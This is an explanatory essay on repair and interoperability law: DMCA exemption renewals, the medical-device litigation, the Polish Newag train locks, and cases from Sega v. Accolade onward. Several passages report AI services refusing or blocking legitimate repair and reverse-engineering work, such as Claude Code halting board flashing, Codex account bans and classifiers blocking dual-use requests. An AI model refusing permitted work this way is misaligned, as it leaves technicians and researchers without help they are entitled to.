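| October 2027 | The Librarian adopts the final rule, which lasts until October 2030 |

A petition for a new exemption can be a few plain sentences about the activity, the devices and the obstacle. The first round of comments is harder, because supporters must present all their legal arguments and evidence. Opponents then do the same. The Copyright Office accepts no new issues or evidence in the replies or afterward.

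Renewing an exemption is much easier than getting a new one. The petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need it and swears, from personal knowledge, that neither the facts nor the law have materially changed. If nobody offers what the Copyright Office calls "meaningful opposition", the Office relies on the evidence from earlier cycles.

Opposition to renewing an exemption is meaningful when it includes evidence that the old record is no longer reliable, such as a new court decision or a business model that has changed the market for the software. Speculation doesn't count, nor does a complaint that some people may be doing things the exemption doesn't cover. Opponents therefore can't defeat a renewal just by arguing that someone might abuse the exemption, although AI companies often block dual-use requests because of possible abuse.

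Most exemptions pass easily. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes renewing the exemption for 3D printers, which lets people break locks that reject other companies' printing materials. Those locks serve the same purpose as the check that made the laptop in the first section reject other makers' batteries. Nobody opposed Weinberg's petition, and in October the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

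In all, the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions. It intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for medical devices.

### From the 2021 exemption to the D.C. Circuit

In 2020, independent service organizations, which repair hospital equipment they did not make, asked for permission to bypass the digital locks on medical devices so they could access the software, manuals and other service files stored on them. The Librarian of Congress granted the request in October 2021.

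The exemption covers the software that runs a "lawfully acquired" medical device and related data files. Breaking the lock must be "a necessary step" toward diagnosing, maintaining or repairing the device. According to definitions reprinted in TechNation, a trade publication for medical equipment technicians, repair means restoring a device "to the state of working in accordance with its original specifications", and maintenance means keeping it working to those specifications and any authorized changes to them.

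Two manufacturers' associations, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), sued in February 2022. The trial judge dismissed their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts review agencies' rules. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024), she reasoned that the Library of Congress was part of Congress and therefore not an agency. In June 2024 the appeals court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back.

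Meanwhile, the exemption came up for renewal. The manufacturers opposed it, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, but under that decision a commercial use with the same purpose as the original is less likely to qualify. The Register was not persuaded, and the Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024.

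The trial judge then upheld both decisions in July 2025 and praised the Library's "thorough and well-reasoned explanations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). The manufacturers appealed again and lost on September 1, 2026.

LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reproduces the opinion by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges asked whether the Librarian of Congress had acted reasonably on the evidence available, and they went through the four fair use factors. They did not have to decide whether any particular repair infringed a copyright.

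The first is the purpose of the use. The manufacturers argued that repairers use the software as intended, and for money. Judge Julianna Michelle Childs, who wrote the opinion, answered that manufacturers supply the software to operate a working device, while repairers use it as a tool to fix a broken one. Customers pay for the repairer's labor and skill, not for a copy of the software. This is the most debatable part of the opinion, because the repaired machine goes back to running the same program for the same purpose as before. But the manufacturers had to show that the Librarian's view was unreasonable, not just debatable.

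The other fair use factors were easier to resolve. Both sides agreed that the software is functional, and copyright protects functional works less strongly than artistic ones. Repairers may end up using a whole program, but the repair requires it. In considering the market for the software, the court distinguished lost repair business from lost software sales. Manufacturers may well lose repair contracts because of the exemption, but nobody buys a scanner's operating software without the scanner, as one of the two associations had told the Copyright Office.

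In court the manufacturers made a different argument, that they also produce repair software and license it separately, so a repairer who breaks into that software takes something they sell. The court rejected this because the manufacturers had offered no evidence of it in the rulemaking, where their comments had raised the point "only in vague terms".

### Why the exemption went back for full review

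The next deadline for opposing renewal came four weeks after the ruling, and this time AdvaMed supplied evidence in sworn declarations from device company executives. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, quotes the Office's October notice at length. AdvaMed argued that service software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that operates a device, that different locks protect them, and that manufacturers license and sell them separately. Philips North America and a group representing film, music and video game companies also opposed renewal.

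The Office found that this evidence "may cast uncertainty" on the reliability of the old record. It placed the exemption in Proposed Class 8(b), Medical Device Repair, with requests to expand it.

The Office's decision is consistent with the court's, though it looks like a reversal. The court found that the Librarian had acted reasonably in 2021 and 2024 on the evidence available then. The Office now has evidence that the court said was missing, but it hasn't yet decided whether that evidence is right.

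The new argument is serious. A technician who breaks into a licensed diagnostic program to run diagnostics is using it for the purpose the manufacturer sells it for. The Warhol decision then weighs against fair use, and each unlicensed use may replace a sale. Neither point applies to a technician who reads a pump's operating firmware to find out why the pump stops.

The Librarian could respond by limiting the exemption to operating software. That would address the licensing objection, but it could do little for repairers if the tests they need exist only in the manufacturer's service program.

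AdvaMed's position is also in tension with what the manufacturers said before. To show that repairers had the same purpose as manufacturers, one of the associations described both uses as operating a medical device. The associations now need the Office to accept that servicing has its own software and market. They may be right, but the Office will have reason to ask for licenses and sales figures as well as declarations.

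### The repairers' evidence

Eight petitions asked the Office to renew the medical exemption. The Office set one aside because it consisted of two brief sentences.

TriMedx's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) gives the most concrete example. TriMedx, which maintains equipment for rural and urban hospitals, swore that within the past year a manufacturer had withheld software keys it needed to install, adjust and test a device as federal rules for X-ray equipment require. The manufacturer offered to do the work itself at a much higher price, so TriMedx and the hospital could either pay that or leave the device unusable. They got the keys only after long negotiations.

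TriMedx's account is good evidence that manufacturers use locks to control the repair business. It is weaker evidence for the exemption, because TriMedx solved the problem by negotiating and does not say that it broke a lock or that having the right to do so helped in the talks. TriMedx also doesn't name the manufacturer or the device, so the Office can't check the account with the manufacturer.

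TriMedx also says it needs diagnostic software, service manuals and service keys. AdvaMed says manufacturers sell these materials separately, so the petition partly supports AdvaMed's account of the market, even though TriMedx argues for the opposite result.

iFixit's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) gives a clearer picture of the technical problem. iFixit publishes repair guides and campaigns for the right to repair. It describes a patient monitor with a new battery, sensor or control board. The part works, but the monitor may remain unusable until someone runs restricted service software to calibrate the part, restore the settings or clear an error. An infusion pump may need similar treatment.

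iFixit wrote about what a technician "may need", and it names no hospital where this happened. That is enough for a renewal petition, where the Office expects little, but the full review calls for specific cases. AMT Imaging Solutions, an independent service company, warned that patients would face longer downtime without lawful access. Hospitals hold the records that could support this, including repair invoices and logs of how long each machine was out of service.

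### The safety argument

In its statement on the 2024 appeal, AdvaMed says it sued to stop "unauthorized and unregulated repair companies" from "hacking into life-saving medical devices". These companies repair machines at the request of the hospitals that own them. Anyone who sorted requests by vocabulary would have trouble telling this dispute from a report of an intrusion.

The language reflects a real difference in regulation. As MITA told the Copyright Office in the previous cycle, manufacturers must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), run a quality management system and report malfunctions that cause injury. MITA argued that no comparable controls ensure that independent repairers return a device to a safe condition. In AuntMinnie's *Right to repair standoff continues*, at the end of 2025, an AdvaMed board member called for consistent standards, qualifications and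 documentation for everyone who repairs equipment.

These requests are reasonable, but they are mostly matters for the FDA or Congress. Copyright law is a poor tool for ensuring safe repair, since a manufacturer can license its software to a careless technician or refuse a careful one. Ending the exemption would not set any standard for repair work.

In a cover note, the FDA (2024) explains that Copyright Office staff contacted it because participants in the rulemaking had cited the agency's authority over medical devices. According to *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption* (Kerwin, 2024), the agency replied that it supported circumvention "solely to obtain data access" for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, but would not support circumvention to modify a device.

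Kerwin is general counsel to a trade association of independent equipment sellers and repairers, so he had a side in the dispute. But the Register made the same point in the recommendation. Kerwin later reported that the Register noted the FDA did not share the opponents' view that the exemption would make devices less safe.

The FDA, which is responsible for device safety, therefore found the line between repair and modification more useful than a general ban. The two can look alike in a decompiler. Clearing an error after replacing a pump's sensor and raising the pump's maximum dose may each change only a few bytes, but clearing the error restores the original specification, while raising the dose departs from it.

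### Vehicles and commercial kitchens

Renewal has been easier for the vehicle exemption, which covers cars, boats and farm machinery. The Office intends to renew it despite concerns from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, presumably because it found nothing in those concerns that undermined the earlier record.

The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the rule now in force, permits more for vehicles than for medical devices. An owner or a garage may bypass a vehicle's software locks for "lawful modification" as well as for diagnosis and repair. The vehicle must be lawfully acquired, and the exemption does not cover programs accessed through a separate subscription.

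The rule adds that the exemption is "not a safe harbor" from other laws, including the regulations of the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A mechanic who changes an engine's software to increase its power may comply with Section 1201 and still break emissions law. The Librarian decided the copyright question and left pollution to the EPA, much as the FDA keeps its authority over a repaired pump.

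For the 2024 rule, the advocacy group Public Knowledge and iFixit asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment in general, citing examples from soft-serve ice cream machines to factory machinery controllers. The Librarian granted an exemption only for retail-level commercial food preparation equipment, because the evidence of harm was too weak for the rest.

The resulting distinction makes little sense to a technician. Someone may break the lock on a restaurant's ice cream machine to fix it, but the food exemption does not cover a locked controller in an ice cream factory, even if the fault and the fix are the same. (If the controller has no lock, Section 1201 does not apply.) The distinction exists because nobody had given the Office enough evidence about factory controllers. The 2027 cycle includes a broad repair class, which may allow some of that equipment to be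 reconsidered.

This approach also let the Office help restaurants without first settling the harder questions about industrial machinery. An all-or-nothing decision on "commercial equipment" would probably have denied everyone an exemption.

### Device, user and purpose

Section 1201 provides for exempting "a particular class of copyrighted works", and the U.S. Copyright Office defines these classes more narrowly than all computer programs or all films. It starts with the type of work, then narrows the class by the access control, how the work is distributed, the use and sometimes the user, according to *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, its notice for the previous cycle.

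The descriptions below come mainly from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026).

| Exemption | Limit on the user | Permitted purpose | Position after October 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and systems | None stated | Diagnosis, maintenance, repair | Full review |
| Cars, boats, farm vehicles | None stated | Diagnosis, repair, modification | Renewal expected |
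| Operational data from vehicles | Owners, lessees and people acting for them | Accessing, storing and sharing the data | Renewal expected |
| Retail-level food equipment | None stated | Diagnosis, maintenance, repair | Renewal expected |
| Consumer devices | None stated | Diagnosis, maintenance, repair | Renewal expected |
| 3D printers | None stated | Use of alternative material | Renewal expected |

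The Copyright Office's repair exemptions depend mainly on the device and the purpose, and seldom on who does the work, so a hospital's own technician and an outside company have the same permission. The Office more often limits who may use an exemption when the purpose is harder to define or the copying is more extensive. For example, only researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities, and staff or students working under them, may break locks on large collections of books for computer analysis, and the game preservation exemption gives libraries and archives some permissions that players do not have. The exemption for good-faith security research, which the Office also intends to renew, depends heavily on purpose.

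The access programs of Anthropic and OpenAI focus first on who the user is and whether they do security work. An independent technician working on a hospital's infusion pump is a poor fit for Anthropic's Defense Access but a good fit for the medical exemption, since the hospital acquired the pump lawfully and wants it repaired.

However, an AI company could not simply copy the Office's method. The Librarian can write a rule about purpose because a court can later examine a technician's purpose using documents and witnesses. A classifier has to decide in the middle of a conversation, and any user can claim that the pump was lawfully acquired. But the request itself often contains signs of the device and task involved. Firmware from an infusion pump looks different from code from a company's login server, and a question about a calibration error is different from one about getting in over the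 network. These signs can mislead, since an attacker may also be interested in the pump, but they are more informative than the fact that a user has pasted in decompiled code.

The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. People who want a new exemption must prove that the ban is hurting them, often before they can lawfully do the work they describe. This is slow and expensive, and it favors groups with lawyers. Once an exemption exists, though, opponents need evidence to remove it, and the Office has to explain its decision in public. A user whom a classifier blocks by mistake can send feedback, but has no record to consult and no deadline for an answer.

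The medical exemption stays in force until October 2027, whatever happens in the review. If the Librarian then lets it lapse, a technician who breaks the lock on an infusion pump to repair it will violate Section 1201, even though the same repair was lawful a month earlier. The lapse would not make answers about the pump's firmware more useful to attackers, so an AI company would have no security reason to start refusing those questions.

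## The Newag trains in Poland

In early 2022, mechanics at Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent train workshop in Poland, could not get a train to move after taking it apart, sending its parts away for inspection and reassembling it by the manual. Unlike the American hospital repairers, they did not know that digital locks were in their way.

Newag, a manufacturer in Nowy Sącz, had built the train, an electric model called the Impuls. Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, owned eleven, and each needed a major overhaul after a million kilometers. SPS won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 below Newag's, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), which summarizes a talk by the people who later examined the trains.

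The cab display showed the train as ready, but when the driver pushed the lever forward, the brakes released and nothing else happened. Redford, q3k and MrTick call this a locked train in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*. A second Impuls failed the same way after its overhaul, as did one at another workshop in Szczecin. The manual, some 20,000 pages long, did not explain the failure. With six trains out of service, the railway cut its timetable, and SPS owed more than $1,000 in penalties for each day a train stood idle.

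Someone at SPS then searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. Its members Michał Kowalczyk (Redford) and Sergiusz Bazański (q3k) took the job, along with Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick), who had worked in industrial automation.

### Reading the train's computer

SPS gave the team a stationary train, two spare control computers and the computer maker's development kit. The kit could load software onto a computer but not copy it off. The team listened to the network that links the train's components, but understood little of the traffic without documentation. They loaded an old software version onto one of the spare computers, and it stopped working. Eventually they found a debugging interface, a connection that engineers use to inspect a chip, and copied the memory through it byte by byte.

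The processor was a TriCore, which is common in cars but was poorly supported by most disassemblers, so the team improved Ghidra's support for it. They copied the memory of more computers, from both working and stuck trains. Nearly every train had a different version of the software, which made the code hard to compare. The stored values were more useful, because some were set in one train and zero in another.

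The team could test these values at a desk, because a computer taken out of its train would run for a short while before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. That was long enough to show whether the computer was ready to power the motors.

The railway was about to cancel the contract and hand the work to Newag. With less than a day left, the team found a combination of values that seemed to work. Then a capacitor burned out in the last working spare computer, and they had to make one computer out of two broken ones. The next morning the train would not start because they had forgotten to set one value. They set it, and the train moved at 8:42. The railway's delegation arrived at 9:30, and the railway kept the contract.

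### The conditions in the code

Finding out why the trains had stopped took months more. Two numbers in the code, 53.13845 and 17.99011, were map coordinates for a site in Bydgoszcz belonging to PESA, a rival company that builds and services trains. The code defined seven areas around workshops and disabled a train that spent at least ten days in one of them. One area covered Newag's own plant, but the code checked that one only if a separate test setting was on.

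The team also reported that some software locked the train when a component's serial number changed, and that one train had instructions to fail after a million kilometers. Drivers could clear a lock by pressing a particular sequence of buttons, until a software update removed that option after news of the first repaired train. The team examined 29 trains and found that 24 had behavior not described in the official manuals.

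One train refused to run on November 21, 2022, and reported a broken compressor, which the mechanics found to be in perfect order. In C, the condition behind the report amounts to this (the function name is invented):

```c
if (day >= 21 && month >= 11 && year >= 2021)
    report_compressor_failure();
```

Whoever wrote the code probably meant "on or after November 21, 2021", when the train was due for servicing. But the code compares the day, month and year separately. On December 1 the day is 1, so the condition is false again until December 21, and in January the month is too low. The journalist Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the train does lock on November 21, recover on December 1, lock again on December 21 and recover on New Year's Day. Nobody noticed in 2021 because the train had gone in for servicing early and stayed until January.

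A mechanical fault would be very unlikely to follow those dates, so the team must have read this condition correctly. The match does not show who wrote the condition.

The team changed only the control computer's settings, because changing its program would have required the trains to be certified again. The computer stores the two in different kinds of memory. The train with the date condition could not be fixed through its settings, so the team left it as it was.

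### Newag's denial

Newag denies ever building anything into its trains to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing them. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?"), the company says that maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and that it depends on the reputation of its trains, so it has no reason to sabotage them. It blames SPS for taking on a job without the necessary software, licenses or skills, and says that tampering with a train's controls endangers passengers. It argues that any such train should be taken out of service until the license holder has checked it.

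The two sides also disagree about whether Newag offered help. BadCyber reports that Newag refused. According to Newag's chronology, SPS asked in April 2022 for a quote to start one train, and Newag asked for more information and then offered to inspect the train in Nowy Sącz. Newag also said that data from the train's recorder showed tampering. SPS denied this and replied that the train could not travel because SPS had applied for a court-appointed expert to examine it.

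Newag's explanation of the locks has changed. Its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and passed on a theory that the hackers had altered the software and made the trains "go crazy". But Newag later said in its lawsuit that the hackers had installed no modified software. The theory was also weak because the trains had stopped before SPS hired anyone to look at their code.

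A copyright warning on the cab displays also points to the manufacturer. Newag says this means the hackers must have known they were breaking the law. As far as Woźniak could establish, the warning appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, which was also one of the lock conditions. The displays run on separate software from the control computer, so the 21-day limit was in two systems. When Woźniak asked what triggers the warning, Newag said it did not know because it had not written the warning.

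CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, considered the researchers' findings credible. SPS paid for the work, which is a reason for some caution, but Newag has not offered an explanation that fits the calendar, the coordinates and the warnings.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Each side has accused the other of crimes. Newag went to prosecutors in June 2022 over the recorder data, and to Poland's internal security agency and military counterintelligence service in April 2023. After the team gave a public talk in December 2023, Newag complained to both agencies again, saying the talk had spread instructions for hacking trains.

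Investigators also looked into Newag. In February 2024 the acting national prosecutor, Bilewicz (2024), told the speaker of parliament that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. The possible offenses he listed include fraud and damage to computer data important to transport safety, which Article 269 of the criminal code covers. Newag had accused the hackers under the same article.

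In March 2024 the anti-corruption bureau (CBA) began checking a contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania, including "possible technical solutions" that Newag had applied, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. Newag says the competition office rejected a complaint from SPS in 2022 as a private dispute. ROLLINGSTOCK's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that antitrust authorities took up the case after press reports in December 2023. Parliament held three sessions on the trains. *We've not been trained for this*, by Redford, q3k and MrTick, reports that train operators revealed they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took Newag ten minutes.

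In July 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag had sued SPS and the researchers in the Warsaw District Court, alleging defamation and copyright infringement. Hearings on the copyright claim opened on August 28, 2024. Newag demanded almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million, and asked for a closed trial, which the judge refused. By the end of 2024, Newag had several lawsuits open against the team, according to Hackaday's *38C3*.

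Neither the Warsaw court nor the Kraków prosecutors appear to have announced an outcome by December 2026. The note on court cases in Newag's 2025 accounts describes only an old land dispute (Newag, 2026), but this is weak evidence about the suit because a company has less reason to list claims it is making than claims against it.

### The right to correct errors

Newag claims that the team infringed its copyright by copying and decompiling the software without a license. European law sometimes permits this. In *Top System v Belgium*, decided in October 2021, a software company had sued the Belgian state because its recruitment office had decompiled part of a program to switch off a faulty function. The EU Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program without the copyright owner's permission to correct errors that affect its operation, "including where the correction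 consists in disabling a function". EU law separately permits decompiling a program, under stricter conditions, so that other software can work with it.

Only the lawful purchaser has the right to correct errors, and only as far as the correction requires. A buyer who can already get the source code doesn't need to decompile the program. The contract can regulate how errors are corrected, for example by requiring that the supplier make the corrections, but it can't rule out correction altogether.

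Newag contests almost every part of this. It argues first that nobody involved was a lawful holder of the software, because Koleje Dolnośląskie bought the trains without a license for the control system. That is hard to reconcile with the sale, since nobody can drive an Impuls without running its control software. Woźniak wrote in an online discussion of the case that the contract also expressly allowed other workshops to maintain the trains. A harder question is whether the purchaser's right extends to a contractor's contractor, since the Belgian state had done its own decompiling.

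Newag also argues that there was no error. The team found and changed a stored value that stopped the train, and Newag says this was not a repair. If somebody put the locks in deliberately, the program was working as its programmer intended. But the EU court expressly included disabling a function in error correction, and for the railway, a train that won't move is broken even if the programmer intended it to stop.

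Newag's last argument is that decompiling was unnecessary because changing a setting was enough. But when the team started, it didn't know that a setting was to blame, let alone which one. The months of analysis after the first train ran are harder to defend as necessary for that train, though they helped unlock others.

### Applying the AI rules of 2026

The team did all this without AI models, so what follows is an analysis of how the rules Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 would probably treat the same work.

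Neither company lists copying memory through a debugging port as a restricted activity, so a model should help with it. But the request resembles hardware tampering, and Claude Code has stopped people who were only flashing their own boards. Adding TriCore support to Ghidra is ordinary programming. The written policies also appear to allow comparing memory images and explaining decompiled functions, although some Codex users lost their accounts over similar work.

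Searching for the lock conditions is less clear because it resembles the binary scans that Anthropic may flag. A request to "find whatever can disable this train" could come equally from a saboteur or a malware analyst. Anthropic counts malware analysis as benign, and code that waits for a date or a place and then disables a machine is a type of malware called a logic bomb. The team could truthfully have called their work malware analysis, but only after finding the code. In 2022 they could have told a reviewer only that a train would not start.

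Changing the stored values is the step a service would be most likely to block. The user would be asking which bytes to overwrite so that a train's motors get power when its computer is withholding it. The computer might be doing so because a door is open or the brakes have failed, and a model that helped bypass such a check could get passengers killed. Newag had told the press that a "safety system" had stopped the trains.

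The code contains the evidence needed to tell the two apart, since a check for open doors protects passengers and a check for whether a train has spent ten days at a competitor's workshop does not. A model that had worked through the GPS condition with the team would have good grounds to help remove it. A classifier that saw only the last request would lack those grounds, as would a model in a new session, where users often end up after a block.

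The finding could also help an attacker, because someone who knows which value unlocks a train also knows how to lock one. But the team needed physical access to the train's computer to change that value, and anyone with that access can disable a train in simpler ways. The answer would be different for a device the team found in one train, which was connected to a mobile modem and received the lock status from the control computer. Someone who asked whether trains could be stopped through that modem would be looking for a remotely exploitable flaw in public transport, and a service would have good reason to demand proof of permission first.

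The team would have had trouble proving permission, which OpenAI's access program also requires. The railway owned the trains and had entrusted them to SPS, which hired the team, but Newag says that none of them had rights in the software. A reviewer can't be expected to decide a question that is before a Warsaw court. As with malware, accepting permission from the machine's owner would be more workable. Anthropic would also have treated the job as client work, which needs separate approval.

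Even a quick review might have come too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and the team found the right settings with less than a day to go. If Anthropic had blocked the team that night, SPS could have lost the contract, even if Anthropic had later agreed that the block was a mistake.

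## Interoperability from Sega v. Accolade to router jailbreaking

The team that unlocked the Impuls trains decompiled a program to remove a fault in it. Other engineers decompile a program they don't want to change, because they are building something that has to work with it. Interoperability is the ability of one product to work with another, such as a game with a console or a driver with a network card.

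Two products work together only if both follow the same conventions, down to the byte. For example, a console may not run a game unless certain characters appear at a certain address. If the maker doesn't publish these conventions, the binary is often the only complete record of them, so an outsider has to study it. But a disassembler makes a new copy of the code it translates, and copyright law restricts copying. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a US appeals court had to decide whether that makes this kind of study illegal.

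### Accolade and the Genesis console

Accolade, a game developer, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a license, but that would have given Sega the exclusive right to manufacture Accolade's games. So Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console and printed out the code.

According to the Ninth Circuit's *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Accolade's engineers compared three Sega game programs to find what they had in common. They also loaded the code back into a computer, changed it and studied the results. They then wrote a manual describing what the console required, which by their account contained none of Sega's code. Accolade's programmers used the manual to adapt games, most of which already ran on other machines.

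The Genesis III, the newest version of Sega's console, checked each cartridge for the letters S, E, G and A in a set place and would not run a game without them. An Accolade engineer had already noticed start-up code in every Sega game that seemed to do nothing, and had warned that a future Sega device might need it. Accolade added this code to its games in a file of 20 to 25 bytes, while the games themselves were 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes long. One game still failed on the Genesis III, apparently because a programmer had put the code in the wrong place.

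Sega sued, and the trial judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's code and to recall its games. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It rejected Accolade's argument that copies made along the way, such as printouts and working files, are lawful if the finished game is original, but it found that making them was fair use.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas or functions. Anyone can read an accounting textbook and adopt its system without copying its text, but machine code has to be disassembled to be understood, and disassembly makes a copy. If disassembly always infringed copyright, the owner would control the program's functions too. The law grants that control only through patents, and Sega had no patent on the console.

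Accolade was a commercial rival, but it had copied the code to learn what the console required, and it sold its own games. The judges thought customers might well buy both companies' games, so Sega would lose little. Accolade copied entire programs, which counted against it, but only slightly because its final use of them was so limited.

The court held that disassembly is fair use if it is "the only way to gain access to the ideas and functional elements" of a program and the person has a legitimate reason for seeking that access. The trial judge had thought Accolade could use a "clean room", in which programmers see only a specification and never the rival's code. The appeals court replied that someone would first have to disassemble the code to write the specification. It added that disassembly is often unnecessary when a program's workings are visible on the screen.

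The ruling protected only the copies that Accolade made while studying the code. Sega could still sue over the finished games if they contained its protected work.

### Connectix and the PlayStation

Eight years later, the same court considered a product that competed with the console itself. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To build it, Connectix had to imitate both the PlayStation's hardware and its firmware, which Sony called the BIOS.

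The Ninth Circuit's *Sony Computer Entertainment, Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (2000) describes how Connectix's engineers copied the BIOS from a chip in a console they had bought and ran it on their own computers, on top of software that imitated the console's hardware. A debugger showed them the signals passing between the BIOS and this software. When this did not explain a problem, they disassembled the relevant part of the BIOS. Sony refused their request for technical help. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

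The trial judge thought the Accolade ruling covered only studying code, so he ruled against Connectix because it had used Sony's code in developing its product. The appeals court called this distinction artificial, since Accolade had also run and modified the code it was studying.

Sony then argued that Connectix had made more copies than it needed, because its engineers could have disassembled the whole BIOS once and worked from that. The court replied that most of the copies were made when engineers switched on their computers, which loaded the BIOS into memory again, and that they would have made far fewer by leaving the machines running. The court required the method to be necessary, not the number of copies, and did not want to supervise software companies' engineering "in minute detail".

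The court accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but said copyright did not give Sony control over the market for devices that play its games. A Connectix engineer had also downloaded a copy of the BIOS from the internet, but the company abandoned it after realizing it was the Japanese version. The judges did not decide whether the download infringed Sony's copyright. They said only that it had played little part in the product and that money would be an adequate remedy.

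### Blizzard and the substitute game server

The game company Blizzard Entertainment ran Battle.net, a free service that let owners of its games play each other online. Some players were frustrated with the service, so volunteers wrote bnetd, a free substitute server. They learned how the server needed to communicate with the games mainly by recording the traffic between a game and Battle.net.

The project resembled Accolade's, but Blizzard won, partly because of its contract terms. Anyone installing a game had to click "I Agree" to terms that prohibited reverse engineering, and the Battle.net terms also prohibited substitute servers. In *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, held that the volunteers had given up any right to reverse engineer. The box mentioned the terms without printing them, though a buyer who rejected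 them could return the game within 30 days.

The other reason was piracy. Most of the games came with a unique key, and Battle.net checked that each key was valid and that nobody else was using it. The bnetd server accepted every key, so pirated copies worked on it. The court treated the key check as an access control and held that the volunteers had violated Section 1201 both by bypassing it and by distributing software that bypassed it.

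The volunteers relied on Section 1201(f), the permanent US exemption for reverse engineering. The court rejected that defense because it considered their circumvention infringement. This is the weakest part of the opinion, since the copying it discusses there was done by people playing pirated games, not by the volunteers who wrote the server, although one volunteer had also made an unauthorized copy of a game for testing. Blizzard kept its method for checking keys secret, so the volunteers had no obvious way to turn pirates away. Still, a server that admits pirated copies is much harder to defend than one that admits only paying customers.

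### The US and EU conditions

Congress wrote Section 1201(f) in 1998, and the legal treatise Digital Law Online notes that the law's legislative history endorsed the Accolade ruling. Article 6 of the EU Software Directive contains similar provisions. The conditions below come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* and the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009).

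| | Section 1201(f) | Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted act | Getting past an access control on a program | Copying and decompiling a program without the owner's permission |
| Lawful user | Someone who lawfully obtained the right to use a copy | Someone with a right to use a copy, or a person they authorize |
| Purpose | Solely to find what an independently created program needs in order to work with other programs | The same, and decompiling must be indispensable |
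| Availability | The information was not readily available to that person | The same |
| Extent | A particular portion of the program | Only the parts necessary for interoperability |
| Sharing the results | Solely for interoperability, and without breaking other laws | Only when the new program's interoperability requires it |
| Copyright limit | No infringement | No program substantially similar in expression, and no unreasonable harm to the owner |

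Section 1201(f) permits breaking a lock but leaves the copying to fair use, while Article 6 permits the copying. In the EU, any contract term that contradicts Article 6 is void, so Blizzard's ban on reverse engineering could not have overridden it. Decompiling a program to correct errors, as the Polish railway wanted to do, does not have to meet Article 6's conditions, according to IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program*.

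The US exemption also lets people make and share circumvention tools for interoperability, which the three-year exemptions do not. In 2003 Static Control, a supplier of toner cartridge parts, asked for a three-year exemption so that its cartridges could work in Lexmark printers. The Register of Copyrights recommended against it because Section 1201(f) already appeared to allow what Static Control wanted, according to the technology-policy blog Project DISCO.

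### A driver for an unsupported network card

The network card discussed earlier, which its maker supports only on Windows, is a good test of these conditions. Suppose the developer decompiles the Windows driver and finds these lines (invented for this example):

```c
FUN_00014a20(base, 0x10, 1);
FUN_00014b08(20);
FUN_00014a20(base, 0x14, 0x8003);
```

From the rest of the code, the developer works out that one function writes a number to a register on the card and the other waits for some milliseconds. The developer's notes say: "Write 1 to register 0x10, wait 20 milliseconds, write 0x8003 to register 0x14." The new Linux driver then does the same with Linux's own functions:

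```c
iowrite32(1, base + 0x10);
msleep(20);
iowrite32(0x8003, base + 0x14);
```

The two versions look alike because the card will not start any other way. The numbers are functional, much like the start-up code that Accolade put into its games.

If the maker distributes the driver as an ordinary file, the developer breaks no lock and does not need the Section 1201(f) exemption, but fair use or Article 6 still has to cover the copying. If the maker has encrypted the driver, a US developer needs the exemption as well. A check inside the card that rejects other drivers is harder to classify. In 2004 another appeals court held that a similar check in Lexmark's printers did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read it. The Eighth Circuit refused to apply that reasoning to Battle.net.

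The developer owns the card and got the driver from its maker, which should be enough to make them a lawful user. Someone working from a leaked internal version of the driver would not qualify.

The Linux driver is independently created, but it replaces the Windows driver instead of working with it. Section 1201(f) in the United States and the EU directive both allow this because the new program may work with any "other programs", including the card's firmware. A card with no firmware is a problem under Section 1201(f), which defines interoperability as an exchange of information between computer programs. The EU directive fits that case better because it describes software and hardware working together and aims to connect components from different manufacturers.

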